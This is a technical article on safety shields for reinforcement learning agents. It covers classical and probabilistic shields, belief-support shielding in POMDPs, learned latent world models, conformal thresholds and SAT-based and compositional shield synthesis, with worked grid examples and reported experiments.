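# Shielding under partial observability and with learned latent world models

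## Shields, hidden states and learned world models

A shield is a runtime component that checks each action an agent proposes and permits, blocks or replaces it. This keeps the system the agent controls within a stated safety requirement, regardless of what the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and will eventually try something harmful. Control engineers use a similar component called a safety filter.

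A classical shield uses the true state of the system and a correct model of how actions change that state. Many systems provide neither. For example, a robot that steers by camera receives only pixels, different situations can produce the same pixels, and there may be no written model of the physics. Researchers have therefore built shields that use probabilities over hidden states and, more recently, shields that run inside a neural network's learned model of the world. What researchers can prove about these shields depends on whether they lack the true state, a correct model, or both.

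### Shields computed from a known model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, an initial state $s_0$, a set of actions and a transition function $\mathcal P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random and may use the history. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each step and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

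A safety specification requires that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues define it as a specification where every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which the violation can no longer be undone. Examples are the rules that a tank must always hold at least a litre of water and that an open valve must stay open for three seconds. The valve rule depends on the past, but a counter added to the state can record how long the valve has been open. With such additions, the specification can be expressed as a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter.

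Take a robot on six cells:

| A | B | G (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| C | D (ice) | P (pit) |

The robot can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is, and on the ice every action slides it right, into the pit. Computing a shield starts with all the cells except P and repeatedly removes any cell that has no action sure to keep the robot among the remaining cells. The first cell removed is D, where every action leads to the pit. The procedure then stops, because A, B, C and G each have an action that avoids both D and P. These four cells form the winning region, the states from which some policy is sure to meet the specification. The shield blocks the actions that could lead out of this region, which are down in B, right in C and down in G, and allows all others.

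The shield blocks the move from B even though landing on the ice is not yet a failure, which shows why it needs a model. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to start braking long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which braking would come too late, and it can only find those states by calculating ahead. The model can be coarse, as long as it covers everything the real system might do.

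A shield of this kind can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (a pre-shield), or afterwards, by correcting an unsafe choice (a post-shield). The same short induction proves safety in both cases. The run starts inside the winning region, every permitted action keeps it inside, and every state inside has at least one permitted action. The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so the guarantee holds from the first random move of training. The shield also interferes as little as possible, and it never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe. A shield's permissiveness is how many safe actions it leaves available, and a shield that leaves few is called conservative.

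### Bounding the probability of failure

Now suppose that the floor in B is slick, and that a robot moving right slips down onto the ice with probability 0.05. The classical shield blocks that move too, because it could lead out of the winning region. The robot can't reach the goal without making that move, so it stays safe but never gets there.

The obvious remedy is to tolerate a small probability of failure. The specification becomes a bound $\nu$ on the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state, and the common way to enforce it is a threshold on each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a software tool that works like this. Let $V_{\min}(s')$ be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The risk of an action is then

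$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathcal P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s').$$

The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one. Moving right in B has risk $0.05\cdot 1+0.95\cdot 0=0.05$. With a threshold of 0.05, the value in the tool's sample code, the robot may cross.

The robot may also move back left from G, which is harmless, and cross again. The shield evaluates each crossing separately, so after twenty crossings the robot has fallen into the pit with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, about 64%. The flaw is that $V_{\min}$ is calculated as if the safest possible policy takes over after this one action, but nothing forces the robot to switch to that policy.

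The problem can also occur without a loop. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In $s_0$, a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to $s_1$, while a careful action always leads to $s_1$. State $s_1$ offers the same choice on the way to $s_2$, where failure has probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. With a bound of 0.2, the risky action passes in both $s_0$ and $s_1$, because its risk in each is $0.1+0.9\cdot 0.1=0.19$. But a policy that takes it in both states fails with probability 0.271, which is above the bound.

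One option is to divide the risk budget $\nu$ equally over the $T$ steps of a run, so that each action may carry a risk of at most $\nu/T$. If the safest policy from the start never fails, this keeps the total risk within $\nu$, but it is usually far too strict. A budget of 5% over twenty steps allows only 0.25% per action, which again permanently blocks the crossing from B. A shield could instead track the risk already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that this cannot always make it both safe and maximally permissive, as the classical shield was. For any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both. In their example, the bound is 0.5 and a coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room is within the bound, but a policy that takes it in both fails for certain. During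 a run, the shield observes what the agent does in one room but not what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits both fatal doors, it lets an unsafe policy through; if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that was within the bound.

The gap is large in practice. Heck and colleagues tested a greedy agent on a power-management problem with a bound of 0.01. A shield that limits how far each action may raise the risk above its minimum permitted every action, and the run failed with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield. The shields they build from logged histories kept the failure probability at 0.010 and still permitted 79% of the agent's actions. On a drone-delivery task with a bound of 0.2, the classical shield permitted 21% of a greedy agent's actions and the log-built shield permitted 66%. These results depend on exact knowledge of the MDP, because the method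 rechecks the worst policy the shield would permit each time it adds a permission. With a learned model, that check no longer has an exact MDP to use, but designers may still be tempted to put a threshold on each step.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function $O(z\mid s)$, the probability of observing $z$ when the system is in state $s$. The agent receives $z$ and never $s$. Its best substitute for the state is a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the actions and observations so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns belief $b$ into

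$$b'(s')=\frac{O(z\mid s')\sum_{s}\mathcal P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(z\mid s'')\sum_{s}\mathcal P(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

The inner sum gives the probability that the action led to each state $s'$. The factor $O(z\mid s')$ weights that probability by how likely the observation $z$ is in $s'$, and the denominator makes the results sum to one.

The robot is again on its grid, in A or B with probability 0.5 each, and it moves left. From B it reaches A with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, because its wheels sometimes spin. From A it bumps the wall and stays. The predicted probabilities are therefore 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A sensor that checks for a wall on the left then reports that the way is clear. It does so with probability 0.9 in B and, wrongly, with probability 0.2 in A. Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities gives weights of $0.2\cdot 0.9=0.18$ for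 A and $0.9\cdot 0.1=0.09$ for B. Dividing by their sum, 0.27, gives a belief of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

A shield that uses only the most likely state looks up A in its table, where moving down leads to the harmless cell C, and permits the move. But with probability 1/3 the robot is in B and slides into the pit. A better sensor makes such accidents rarer but doesn't remove the defect, because the lookup still discards how likely the other states are and how bad they would be. A shield that used the whole belief could permit moving up instead, which is harmless in both cells.

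There are two natural ways to use the whole belief. The first is to add up the probability of all the states in which a perfect-information shield would permit the action, and require the total to reach a threshold. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from this rule. In this example, moving down would score 2/3 and fail any sensible threshold. The second is to keep only the belief support, the set of states with positive probability, and require the action to be safe from all of them. The first method has the same problem as thresholds on single actions, and any error in the sensor model also affects its total. If the designer had set the probability of a false reading in A to 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same calculation would have given A a probability of 0.86.

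An agent that tracks its belief still needs a shield to rule out unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) distinguish a state estimator, which condenses the history, from a shield, which determines which actions leave a safe continuation open. In their experiments, agents that had only the estimator still made unsafe choices while exploring. A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs even when it has few states, and finding a reward-optimal policy is undecidable in general, even when the model is fully known. Practical shields therefore rely on a coarser summary of the history.

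### Learned world models

Carr and colleagues could assume a known list of states. With camera images there is usually no such list, and a latent world model learns a substitute. It consists of an encoder, which maps observations to a compact internal state called the latent, together with a learned model of how actions change that latent. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, set the problem up as a POMDP whose observations are images, and introduced the recurrent state-space model that the Dreamer family of agents went on to use. In the third version of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, the parts are these:

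| Part | Rule | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ | carries a memory of the past forward |
| Encoder | $z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ | compresses the new image $x_t$, given the memory |
| Latent dynamics | $\hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$ | predicts $z_t$ without the image |
| Reward and continue heads | $\hat r_t\sim p(\hat r_t\mid h_t,z_t)$, $\hat c_t\sim p(\hat c_t\mid h_t,z_t)$ | predict the reward and whether the episode goes on |
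| Decoder | $\hat x_t\sim p(\hat x_t\mid h_t,z_t)$ | reconstructs the image |

At each step the network updates $h_t$ from the last action, predicts $\hat z_t$, and then computes $z_t from the image when it arrives. The pair $(h_t,z_t)$ serves as the state. As in a Bayesian update, a correction follows a prediction, and the 2018 paper describes the encoder as inferring an approximate belief. But the network is not given $\mathcal P$ or $O$, and the latent is a vector with no fixed correspondence to positions or speeds. To look ahead without images, the model feeds its own $\hat z_t$ back in place of $z_t$, which produces the imagined rollouts that some shields rely on.

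The state has a deterministic part and a random part because Hafner and colleagues found in 2018 that good planning needed both. A purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. If the transitions are purely random, the model has difficulty retaining information for more than a few steps.

Training minimises the sum of three losses on replayed experience. The prediction loss penalises errors in the predicted images, rewards and continue flags. The dynamics loss pulls the latent prediction towards the encoder's output. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's output towards the prediction, which makes the latents easier to predict. The last two losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and switch off when it falls below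 1 nat (its natural unit). This is a sensible design for an agent meant to score highly on more than 150 tasks with one configuration.

These losses are weak support for a safety argument because they are averages over whatever the agent happened to experience, and a shield needs the model to be right in rare situations near failure. Training also ignores divergences under 1 nat, which can hide large errors. If the encoder gives some value of the latent probability 0.8, the dynamics model gives it 0.2 and the two agree on everything else, the divergence is only 0.83 nats, so training does not correct the disagreement. An encoder trained to be predictable may also drop small details, such as a crack in the floor that fills a dozen pixels and has never affected the reward. The 2018 paper lists accumulating errors over many steps and overconfidence outside the training data among the standing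 difficulties of learned dynamics. More recently, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports a new objective and architecture for Dreamer 4, but a better average fit does not establish that a model is accurate in rare situations near failure.

None of the standard heads predicts whether a state is unsafe. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) builds a shield on DreamerV3. It assumes that an expert has labelled states as safe or unsafe, and the network must learn to predict those labels from the latent state.

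### Thresholds from held-out data

If a model's errors have no proven bound, one can at least measure them on data that played no part in training. Split conformal prediction turns such measurements into a threshold with a stated error probability. Suppose a network estimates from an image $X$ the distance to the nearest obstacle, and $Y$ is the true distance. For each of $n$ held-out pairs, compute a score $S_i$ that grows with the error, for instance the estimate minus the true distance. Sort the scores and take as threshold

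$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest of }S_1,\dots,S_n,$$

or infinity if that position exceeds $n$. For a new image the claim is that the true distance is at least the estimate minus $\hat q$, and

$$\Pr\left(S_{n+1}\le\hat q\right)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 held-out pairs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives in a few lines, assumes only that the $n$ calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it lands at or below the chosen place with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds however inaccurate the network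 is, but a bad network gives a large $\hat q$. If there are no ties, the coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by no more than $1/(n+1)$, an upper bound that *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses in planning radiotherapy. Small error rates require many held-out examples. At $\alpha=0.001$, the threshold is infinite, and so useless, with fewer than 999.

The probability in this guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and the new example, but a deployed shield uses only one calibration set. Given that set, the true coverage is fixed and may be lower than $1-\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of this coverage for independent data without ties, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) writes it as a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, where $k$ is the position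 of the threshold. For 99 examples and $k=95$, the mean coverage is the guaranteed 0.95, but about one calibration set in twenty yields coverage below 0.91. A larger calibration set narrows the spread.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is an average over new examples. Coverage of 95% can mean being right on every image taken in daylight and wrong on every image taken at dusk, if dusk images make up 5% of the data. Hazards are very likely to fall in a small group of cases like this. The exchangeability assumption can also easily fail when a robot uses a shield. Successive frames of one run resemble each other, and a shield that overrides actions changes which images the robot collects, so data from the unshielded robot no longer match. Even when the assumption holds, a 5% error rate per prediction doesn't limit the error rate per run to 5%, because a run contains many predictions.

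### Four things a shield must know or learn

A shield needs at least approximate knowledge of the current state, the dynamics and which states are unsafe, as well as a backup policy that works. On the six-cell grid, the designer supplies the first three and the calculation produces the fourth. In other settings, any of the four can be missing, and the resulting failures differ. If the dynamics are right but the state is wrong, the shield permits an action that would be safe in the assumed state but is unsafe in the actual one, as happened with the robot in B. If the state is right but the dynamics are wrong, the shield puts the point of no return in the wrong place. Missing labels for unsafe states are worse in one respect, because the shield then can't identify an accident even when the model predicts it accurately.

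The backup policy gets less attention than it deserves. A shield that rejects an action must replace it with another, and Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the replacement, such as braking or standing still. Neither would help on the ice. A rejection protects the system only if the replacement is safe from the system's actual state, so the shield must reject the action while a safe replacement still exists.

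Published shields differ greatly in what they are given and what they must learn. Carr and colleagues give their shield the unsafe states and a graph of all possible transitions, without the probabilities. The state is hidden, but the winning region guarantees that some safe action remains. Goodall and Belardinelli start from labels alone. Their shield learns the latent state, the dynamics and the backup policy from experience, and they accept the loss of strict formal guarantees.

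## Belief-support shields built from a known transition graph

Among shields that work without seeing the state, those that track only the belief support offer the strongest guarantee: the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is exactly zero. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) developed a practical way to compute them in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, and Carr and colleagues combined them with deep reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a transition graph that lists the states, the moves each action can make between them, the observations each state can produce and the states to avoid. The graph doesn't include probabilities, so the shield treats a one-in-a-million possibility the same as an even chance.

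### Tracking which states are possible

Consider a robot in a short corridor:

| X (end wall) | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| solid rock | E (exit) | H (hole) |

The robot can move left, right or down. Sideways moves sometimes fail because the wheels spin, and a move into a wall or the rock leaves the robot where it is. Its sensor detects the end wall in X, the exit and the hole, but gives the same reading, "corridor", in K and L. The robot has to reach E without falling into H.

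Let $B$ be the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new support is

$$B'=\{\,s' : O(z\mid s')>0\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal P(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{ for some } s\in B\,\}.$$

This is the Bayesian update, except that it records only which states have positive probability. Suppose $B=\{K,L\}$ and the robot moves left. From K it reaches X or stays, and from L it reaches K or stays, so X, K and L are all possible. The new support is $\{X\}$ if the sensor then reads "end wall", and $\{K,L\}$ again if it reads "corridor".

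### Winning supports

Junges and colleagues work with reach-avoid specifications, which consist of a set REACH of goal states and a set AVOID of unsafe ones. A policy $\pi$ wins from a belief $b$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\mathrm{AVOID})=0\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\mathrm{REACH})=1.$$

A winning region is a set of supports, each with some policy that wins from it. In the corridor, $\{K,L\}$ is winning because the robot can move left until it reads the end wall, move right until the reading changes to "corridor", which puts it in K, and then move down. The wheels could spin for ever, but the probability of that is zero, so the robot is said to win almost surely rather than surely.

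The supports that can follow each action determine what the shield permits:

| Support | Left | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{X\}$ | $\{X\}$ | $\{X\}$ or $\{K\}$ | $\{X\}$ |
| $\{K\}$ | $\{X\}$ or $\{K\}$ | $\{K,L\}$ | $\{E\}$ |
| $\{L\}$ | $\{K,L\}$ | $\{L\}$ | $\{H\}$, blocked |
| $\{K,L\}$ | $\{X\}$ or $\{K,L\}$ | $\{K,L\}$ | $\{E\}$ or $\{H\}$, blocked |

Suppose two robots both read "corridor", but one has a belief of 99:1 in favour of K and the other a belief of 50:50. Moving down would destroy the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.5. The shield blocks the move for both, because both beliefs have the support $\{K,L\}$. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 on the probability of being in a safe cell would let the first robot move down. Under the stricter shield, that robot only has to detour to the end wall. If the sensor could not recognise the end wall,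 though, the robot could never rule out L, and no policy would win from $\{K,L\}$.

### Why the probabilities drop out

A policy that uses only past actions and observations can start from any hidden state, so its chance of reaching the goal from belief $b$ is a weighted average:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\mathrm{REACH})=\sum_{s\in \mathrm{supp}(b)} b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s^\pi(\mathrm{REACH}).$$

An average of probabilities with positive weights equals 1 only if every term equals 1, and then it equals 1 for any other weights too. Likewise, the average chance of reaching AVOID is 0 only if every term is 0. Two beliefs with equal support are therefore either both winning or both not winning, and the method is based on this theorem. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because a smaller support only removes terms from the average. The argument fails for a bound such as "at most 5%", because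 the average then depends on the weights.

The exact transition probabilities also don't affect whether the robot can stay out of AVOID and eventually get to REACH. Safety depends only on whether the graph contains a path into AVOID. For reaching the goal, suppose that every state the robot might be in still has a permitted path to REACH, and that the robot tries each permitted action with at least some fixed positive probability. Because the graph is finite, there are $N$ and $\varepsilon>0$ such that the robot arrives within $N$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$, wherever it is. The chance that it is still travelling after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Different transition probabilities change $\varepsilon$ and the waiting time, but not this limit.

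The path has to exist from every state in the support, and it's easy to get this wrong. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives an example in which a system moves from state 0 to state 1 or 2, which look the same. From state 1 it can move to state 3, but in state 2 it stays forever. In the graph of supports, $\{1,2\}$ is followed by either $\{1,2\}$ or $\{3\}$, so the system seems certain to reach state 3 eventually. If state 3 were the goal, someone who looked only at the supports would wrongly count $\{1,2\}$ as winning.

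### Computing a winning region

The direct method prunes a graph whose nodes are the supports, as in the six-cell grid, starting with the supports that contain an AVOID state. It also deletes any support from which the remaining actions can no longer reach the goal. Junges and colleagues implemented this with the model checker Storm and decision diagrams, which store large sets in compressed form. As they describe it, the method uses only the graph of supports, so it could make the mistake about goals in the example above, but it can't make a mistake about unsafe states.

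The faster method follows individual states and leaves the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, introduced the encoding. It looks for a memoryless policy, meaning one that chooses its actions from the current observation only. One variable for each observation and action records whether the policy may take that action, and one variable for each state records whether the robot can end up there. The formula then requires that:

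1. the policy has at least one action for every observation;
2. if the robot can be in a state, it can also be in every successor of that state under the policy's actions;
3. the robot can never be in an AVOID state;
4. every state the robot can be in has a path to REACH under the policy.

For the last condition, the 2015 encoding counts the steps to the goal, up to a maximum the user chooses. Junges and colleagues instead give each state a real-valued rank and require that some permitted move leads to a lower rank, which handles paths of any length. Their encoding requires an SMT solver, which extends SAT with simple arithmetic.

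Memoryless policies are often too weak. In the corridor, a robot that starts from $\{K,L\}$ must move left when it reads "corridor" before seeing the end wall, and down when it reads "corridor" afterwards. Junges and colleagues solve this by adding shortcuts. The first call to the solver finds a policy that wins from $\{X\}$ and $\{K\}$ by moving right at the end wall and down in the corridor. The second call may use this policy as if it were a single action leading straight to the goal. Moving left in the corridor and taking the shortcut at the end wall is now a memoryless policy that wins from $\{K,L\}$. The algorithm repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. It stores only the largest winning supports, since their subsets win automatically.

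This process can stop before it has found every winning support, but each intermediate result is already a correct winning region. A designer who runs out of time gets a more conservative shield that is still safe. Junges and colleagues ran both methods on one core of a laptop, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. These six models are also the ones that Carr and colleagues later used for learning:

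| Model | Task | States | Belief supports | SAT-based | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle* | reach the exit of a grid with traps, with an uncertain start and step length | 37 | $1.1\cdot10^{9}$ | 2 s | 6 s |
| *Refuel* | cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | $5.6\cdot10^{14}$ | 6 s | 219 s |
| *Rocks* | deliver a valuable rock and never collect a dangerous one | 331 | $3.5\cdot10^{5}$ | 19 s | 400 s |
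| *Evade* | reach a destination ahead of a faster robot, with limited vision | 4,232 | $1.1\cdot10^{8}$ | 142 s | over 15 min |
| *Intercept* | catch another robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | $6.4\cdot10^{10}$ | 116 s | over 15 min |
| *Avoid* | get past patrols that move at uncertain speed | 5,976 | $1.1\cdot10^{15}$ | 167 s | over 15 min |

The SAT-based method also finished the six larger versions, including one of *Rocks* with $7.7\cdot10^{25}$ supports, which took 753 seconds. Junges and colleagues report that the method's regions matched the largest possible ones on their benchmarks, but the decision-diagram method, which would provide the comparison, finished on only three of the twelve.

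### From the region to a mask on actions

During a run, the shield keeps the current support $B$ and works out, for each action, every support that could follow. It permits the action only if all of them lie in the winning region $W$:

$$\nu(B)=\{\,a : \text{every support that can follow } a \text{ from } B \text{ lies in } W\,\}.$$

The agent chooses an action from $\nu(B)$, and the shield updates $B$ with the resulting observation. As with the classical shield, at least one action is always allowed, and any policy that chooses only allowed actions avoids the unsafe states with certainty.

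A robot can obey the mask and still never reach the goal, for example by moving right in the corridor forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal with probability one if its policy is fair, meaning that it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support that keeps recurring. Policies that explore at random are fair, but a trained policy that always picks the action it ranks highest may not be. The theorem does not bound the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

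### How hard the problem is

A model with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ supports, and no algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2009 that deciding whether some policy reaches a goal almost surely is EXPTIME-hard. An earlier algorithm solves this problem in exponential time, so it is EXPTIME-complete and has no polynomial-time algorithm. Earlier results on games with partial observation show that deciding whether some policy avoids unsafe states almost surely is also EXPTIME-complete. Chatterjee and colleagues also showed that winning policies may need memory exponential in the number of states.

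The difficulty comes entirely from the number of supports. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) constructs an exponentially larger model in which the support is visible, then solves safety in time linear in the size of that model and reaching a goal in quadratic time. Restricting the search to memoryless policies also helps. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2015 that finding a winning memoryless policy is NP-complete, and modern SAT solvers can solve many large NP-complete problems.

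No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal or stays safe with at least a given probability other than one. Even approximating the best achievable probability is impossible in general. The 2009 and 2015 papers both take these results from earlier work. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that the problem stays undecidable for policies with finite memory, and gives an exponential-time algorithm for a special class of models whose observations keep disclosing the true state. A designer who wants to tolerate a 1% risk over an unlimited run therefore can't just replace "zero" with "1%" in the method above. For a shield over a fixed number of steps, the question remains decidable because there are only finitely many histories to check.

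### What the graph must contain

Since the shield uses no probabilities, one shield is correct for every system with the same graph. Carr and colleagues use this to set two conditions on the designer's partial model. To guarantee both reaching the goal and avoiding unsafe states, the model must have exactly the same possible transitions as the real system. To guarantee only avoidance, it must contain every real transition but may also contain others that never happen. The sentence introducing their second theorem states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.

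The corridor example shows how a missing transition can make the shield unsafe. Suppose the designer forgets that the wheels can spin. In the designer's model, a move left from $\{K,L\}$ leads either from K to X or from L to K, so the reading "corridor" implies that the robot is in K. The shield updates its support to $\{K\}$ and permits "down", as the theorem requires. But if the wheels did spin, the robot is still in L, which the support no longer contains, and it falls into the hole.

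Sometimes an observation exposes the omission. If a robot is certainly in K and moves left, the faulty model predicts that it will read "end wall". If it reads "corridor" instead, no state fits and the support is empty, so a designer can use an empty support as an alarm. This alarm does not go off in the fatal case above. The starting support and the list of possible observations must also be complete, because an error in either can remove the true state.

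Extra transitions don't endanger the robot, but they can stop it from finishing. If a door sometimes opens in the model but never in reality, the robot may wait there forever. Extra transitions also make the shield more conservative, as do realistic sensors. If there is any chance that the sensor reads "end wall" in L, that reading no longer rules out L, and the robot no longer has a winning strategy in the corridor. Cameras with neural networks often make such errors, so interval shields keep the probabilities.

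### Experiments with learning agents

Carr and colleagues trained agents on the six models in the table with five learning algorithms: REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN, PPO and a discrete version of soft actor-critic with a recurrent memory. Most episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and the rewards were sparse, so an agent could wander for a long time before it learned anything. REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly from the outcomes of whole episodes, trained for 5,000 episodes. An episode could contain at most one violation, and averaged over the six environments the counts were:

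| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros match the theorem's prediction and show that the implementation works. They don't show whether anyone could write a complete graph for a real machine, because the simulated environments and the shields came from the same models. The last row is more surprising, because agents that lost the shield gradually learned to imitate most of it, though 5 violations are still too many where a violation means a crash.

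The shield also made learning faster, mostly because episodes no longer ended in early accidents. In *Obstacle*, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it found the reward before it had learned anything. In *Avoid*, an agent trained using REINFORCE without a shield learned to hide in a corner and got an average reward of −100, when the best possible was 991.

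Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the belief support as an input without restricting their actions. This sped up learning in two environments, including *Obstacle*, because the agent no longer had to infer its possible positions from the history. REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes in *Obstacle* to learn to do so from raw observations, even with a shield.

One run in *Obstacle* shows why the information alone didn't keep agents safe. An unshielded DQN agent, which estimates the future reward of each action, had a support covering two columns of the grid. It valued "south" at 784, more than any other action, because south was good from one of the columns. When only the other column was possible, its estimate for south was −456. The agent went south twice and hit an obstacle. In another test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the shield's list of permitted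 actions, but still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

The shield doesn't always improve performance. In *Evade*, it mostly blocked moves with a very low probability of collision, so unshielded agents rarely collided when they made them. A random agent reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1% without it. In *Refuel* with very short episodes, unshielded agents did better because they risked running out of fuel to reach the goal, while the shield kept making shielded agents go back to recharge.

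### Shielding a planner, one room at a time

The SAT-based method still takes minutes on models with a few thousand states. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, split large models into parts and used the resulting winning regions to shield the POMCP planner. At every step, POMCP simulates thousands of futures from sampled states, called particles, and picks the action with the best average outcome.

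The shield can be added to the search in two ways. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions at the current step before the search starts. On-the-fly backtracking also checks actions in the simulated futures and cuts off any branch that leaves the winning region. Backtracking gives better estimates because the planner no longer values an action by futures that the shield would later forbid.

Both variants check the particles instead of the true support, which weakens the guarantee. The particles can miss an unlikely state, and may then pass a check that the full support would fail. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for prior pruning and say that a sufficiently large set of particles deals with it. Their experiments started with 10,000 particles. If those are independent draws, a state with probability 1 in 10,000 would be missing about 37% of the time. Updating the exact support from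 the graph alongside the particles would remove this risk.

To split the model, they divide a building into rooms and start with the room that contains the goal. They compute that room's winning region, use the winning cells just inside its doors as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and repeat the process outward. They prove that the rooms' regions together form a valid winning region for the whole building, though it may be smaller than the one computed without splitting. In their example, a robot stands just inside a second room, and its only safe plan is to keep going back to the first room and re-entering until it happens to slip one cell further. Each failed attempt puts it back where it started. The calculation for each room has to assume that the other is already winning, so the split shield rejects a cell that a single shield would accept.

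They tested nine models with ten runs each. Without a shield, the planner entered unsafe states in every model, with averages ranging from 0.5 to 192 times per run across models. With a shield it never did, but ten clean runs on one model are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof. Computing a single shield for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine models. The room-by-room method finished on all nine, the largest of which was a *Rocks* model with 1.2 million states. On that model, planning time rose from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds per step. The average return fell from 1,008 to 540 with on-the-fly backtracking and to −119 with prior pruning.

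### Combining shields for parts of a model

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute a separate shield for each part of the model and permit an action only if all of these sub-shields permit it. Each part includes the states just across its border, where its own calculation ends. The sub-shields don't depend on one another, so they can be computed in parallel. They prove a theorem, limited to avoidance, that no permitted action ever leads to an unsafe state, provided the parts cover all states and all starting points.

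This theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will always have a permitted action. Suppose the six-cell grid from before is split into its upper and lower rows, with the icy cell D just across the border from the upper row. Because D isn't the pit, the upper sub-shield permits moving down from B, and the lower sub-shield restricts nothing while the robot is in the upper row. Once the robot is on the ice, every action leads to the pit, so the lower sub-shield blocks them all. The theorem still holds because no permitted action enters the pit. Sheng and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting a border cell as a local goal only after showing that it is winning in the next room. The 2025 algorithm also sets local goals, but it chooses them by position.

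The run times improve clearly on larger models, with a limit of 100,000 seconds:

| Model | States | Single shield | States per part | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| *Refuel*, 16×16 | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| *Evade*, 8×8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| *Evade*, 10×10 | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| *Intercept*, 10×10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
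| *Intercept*, 16×16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

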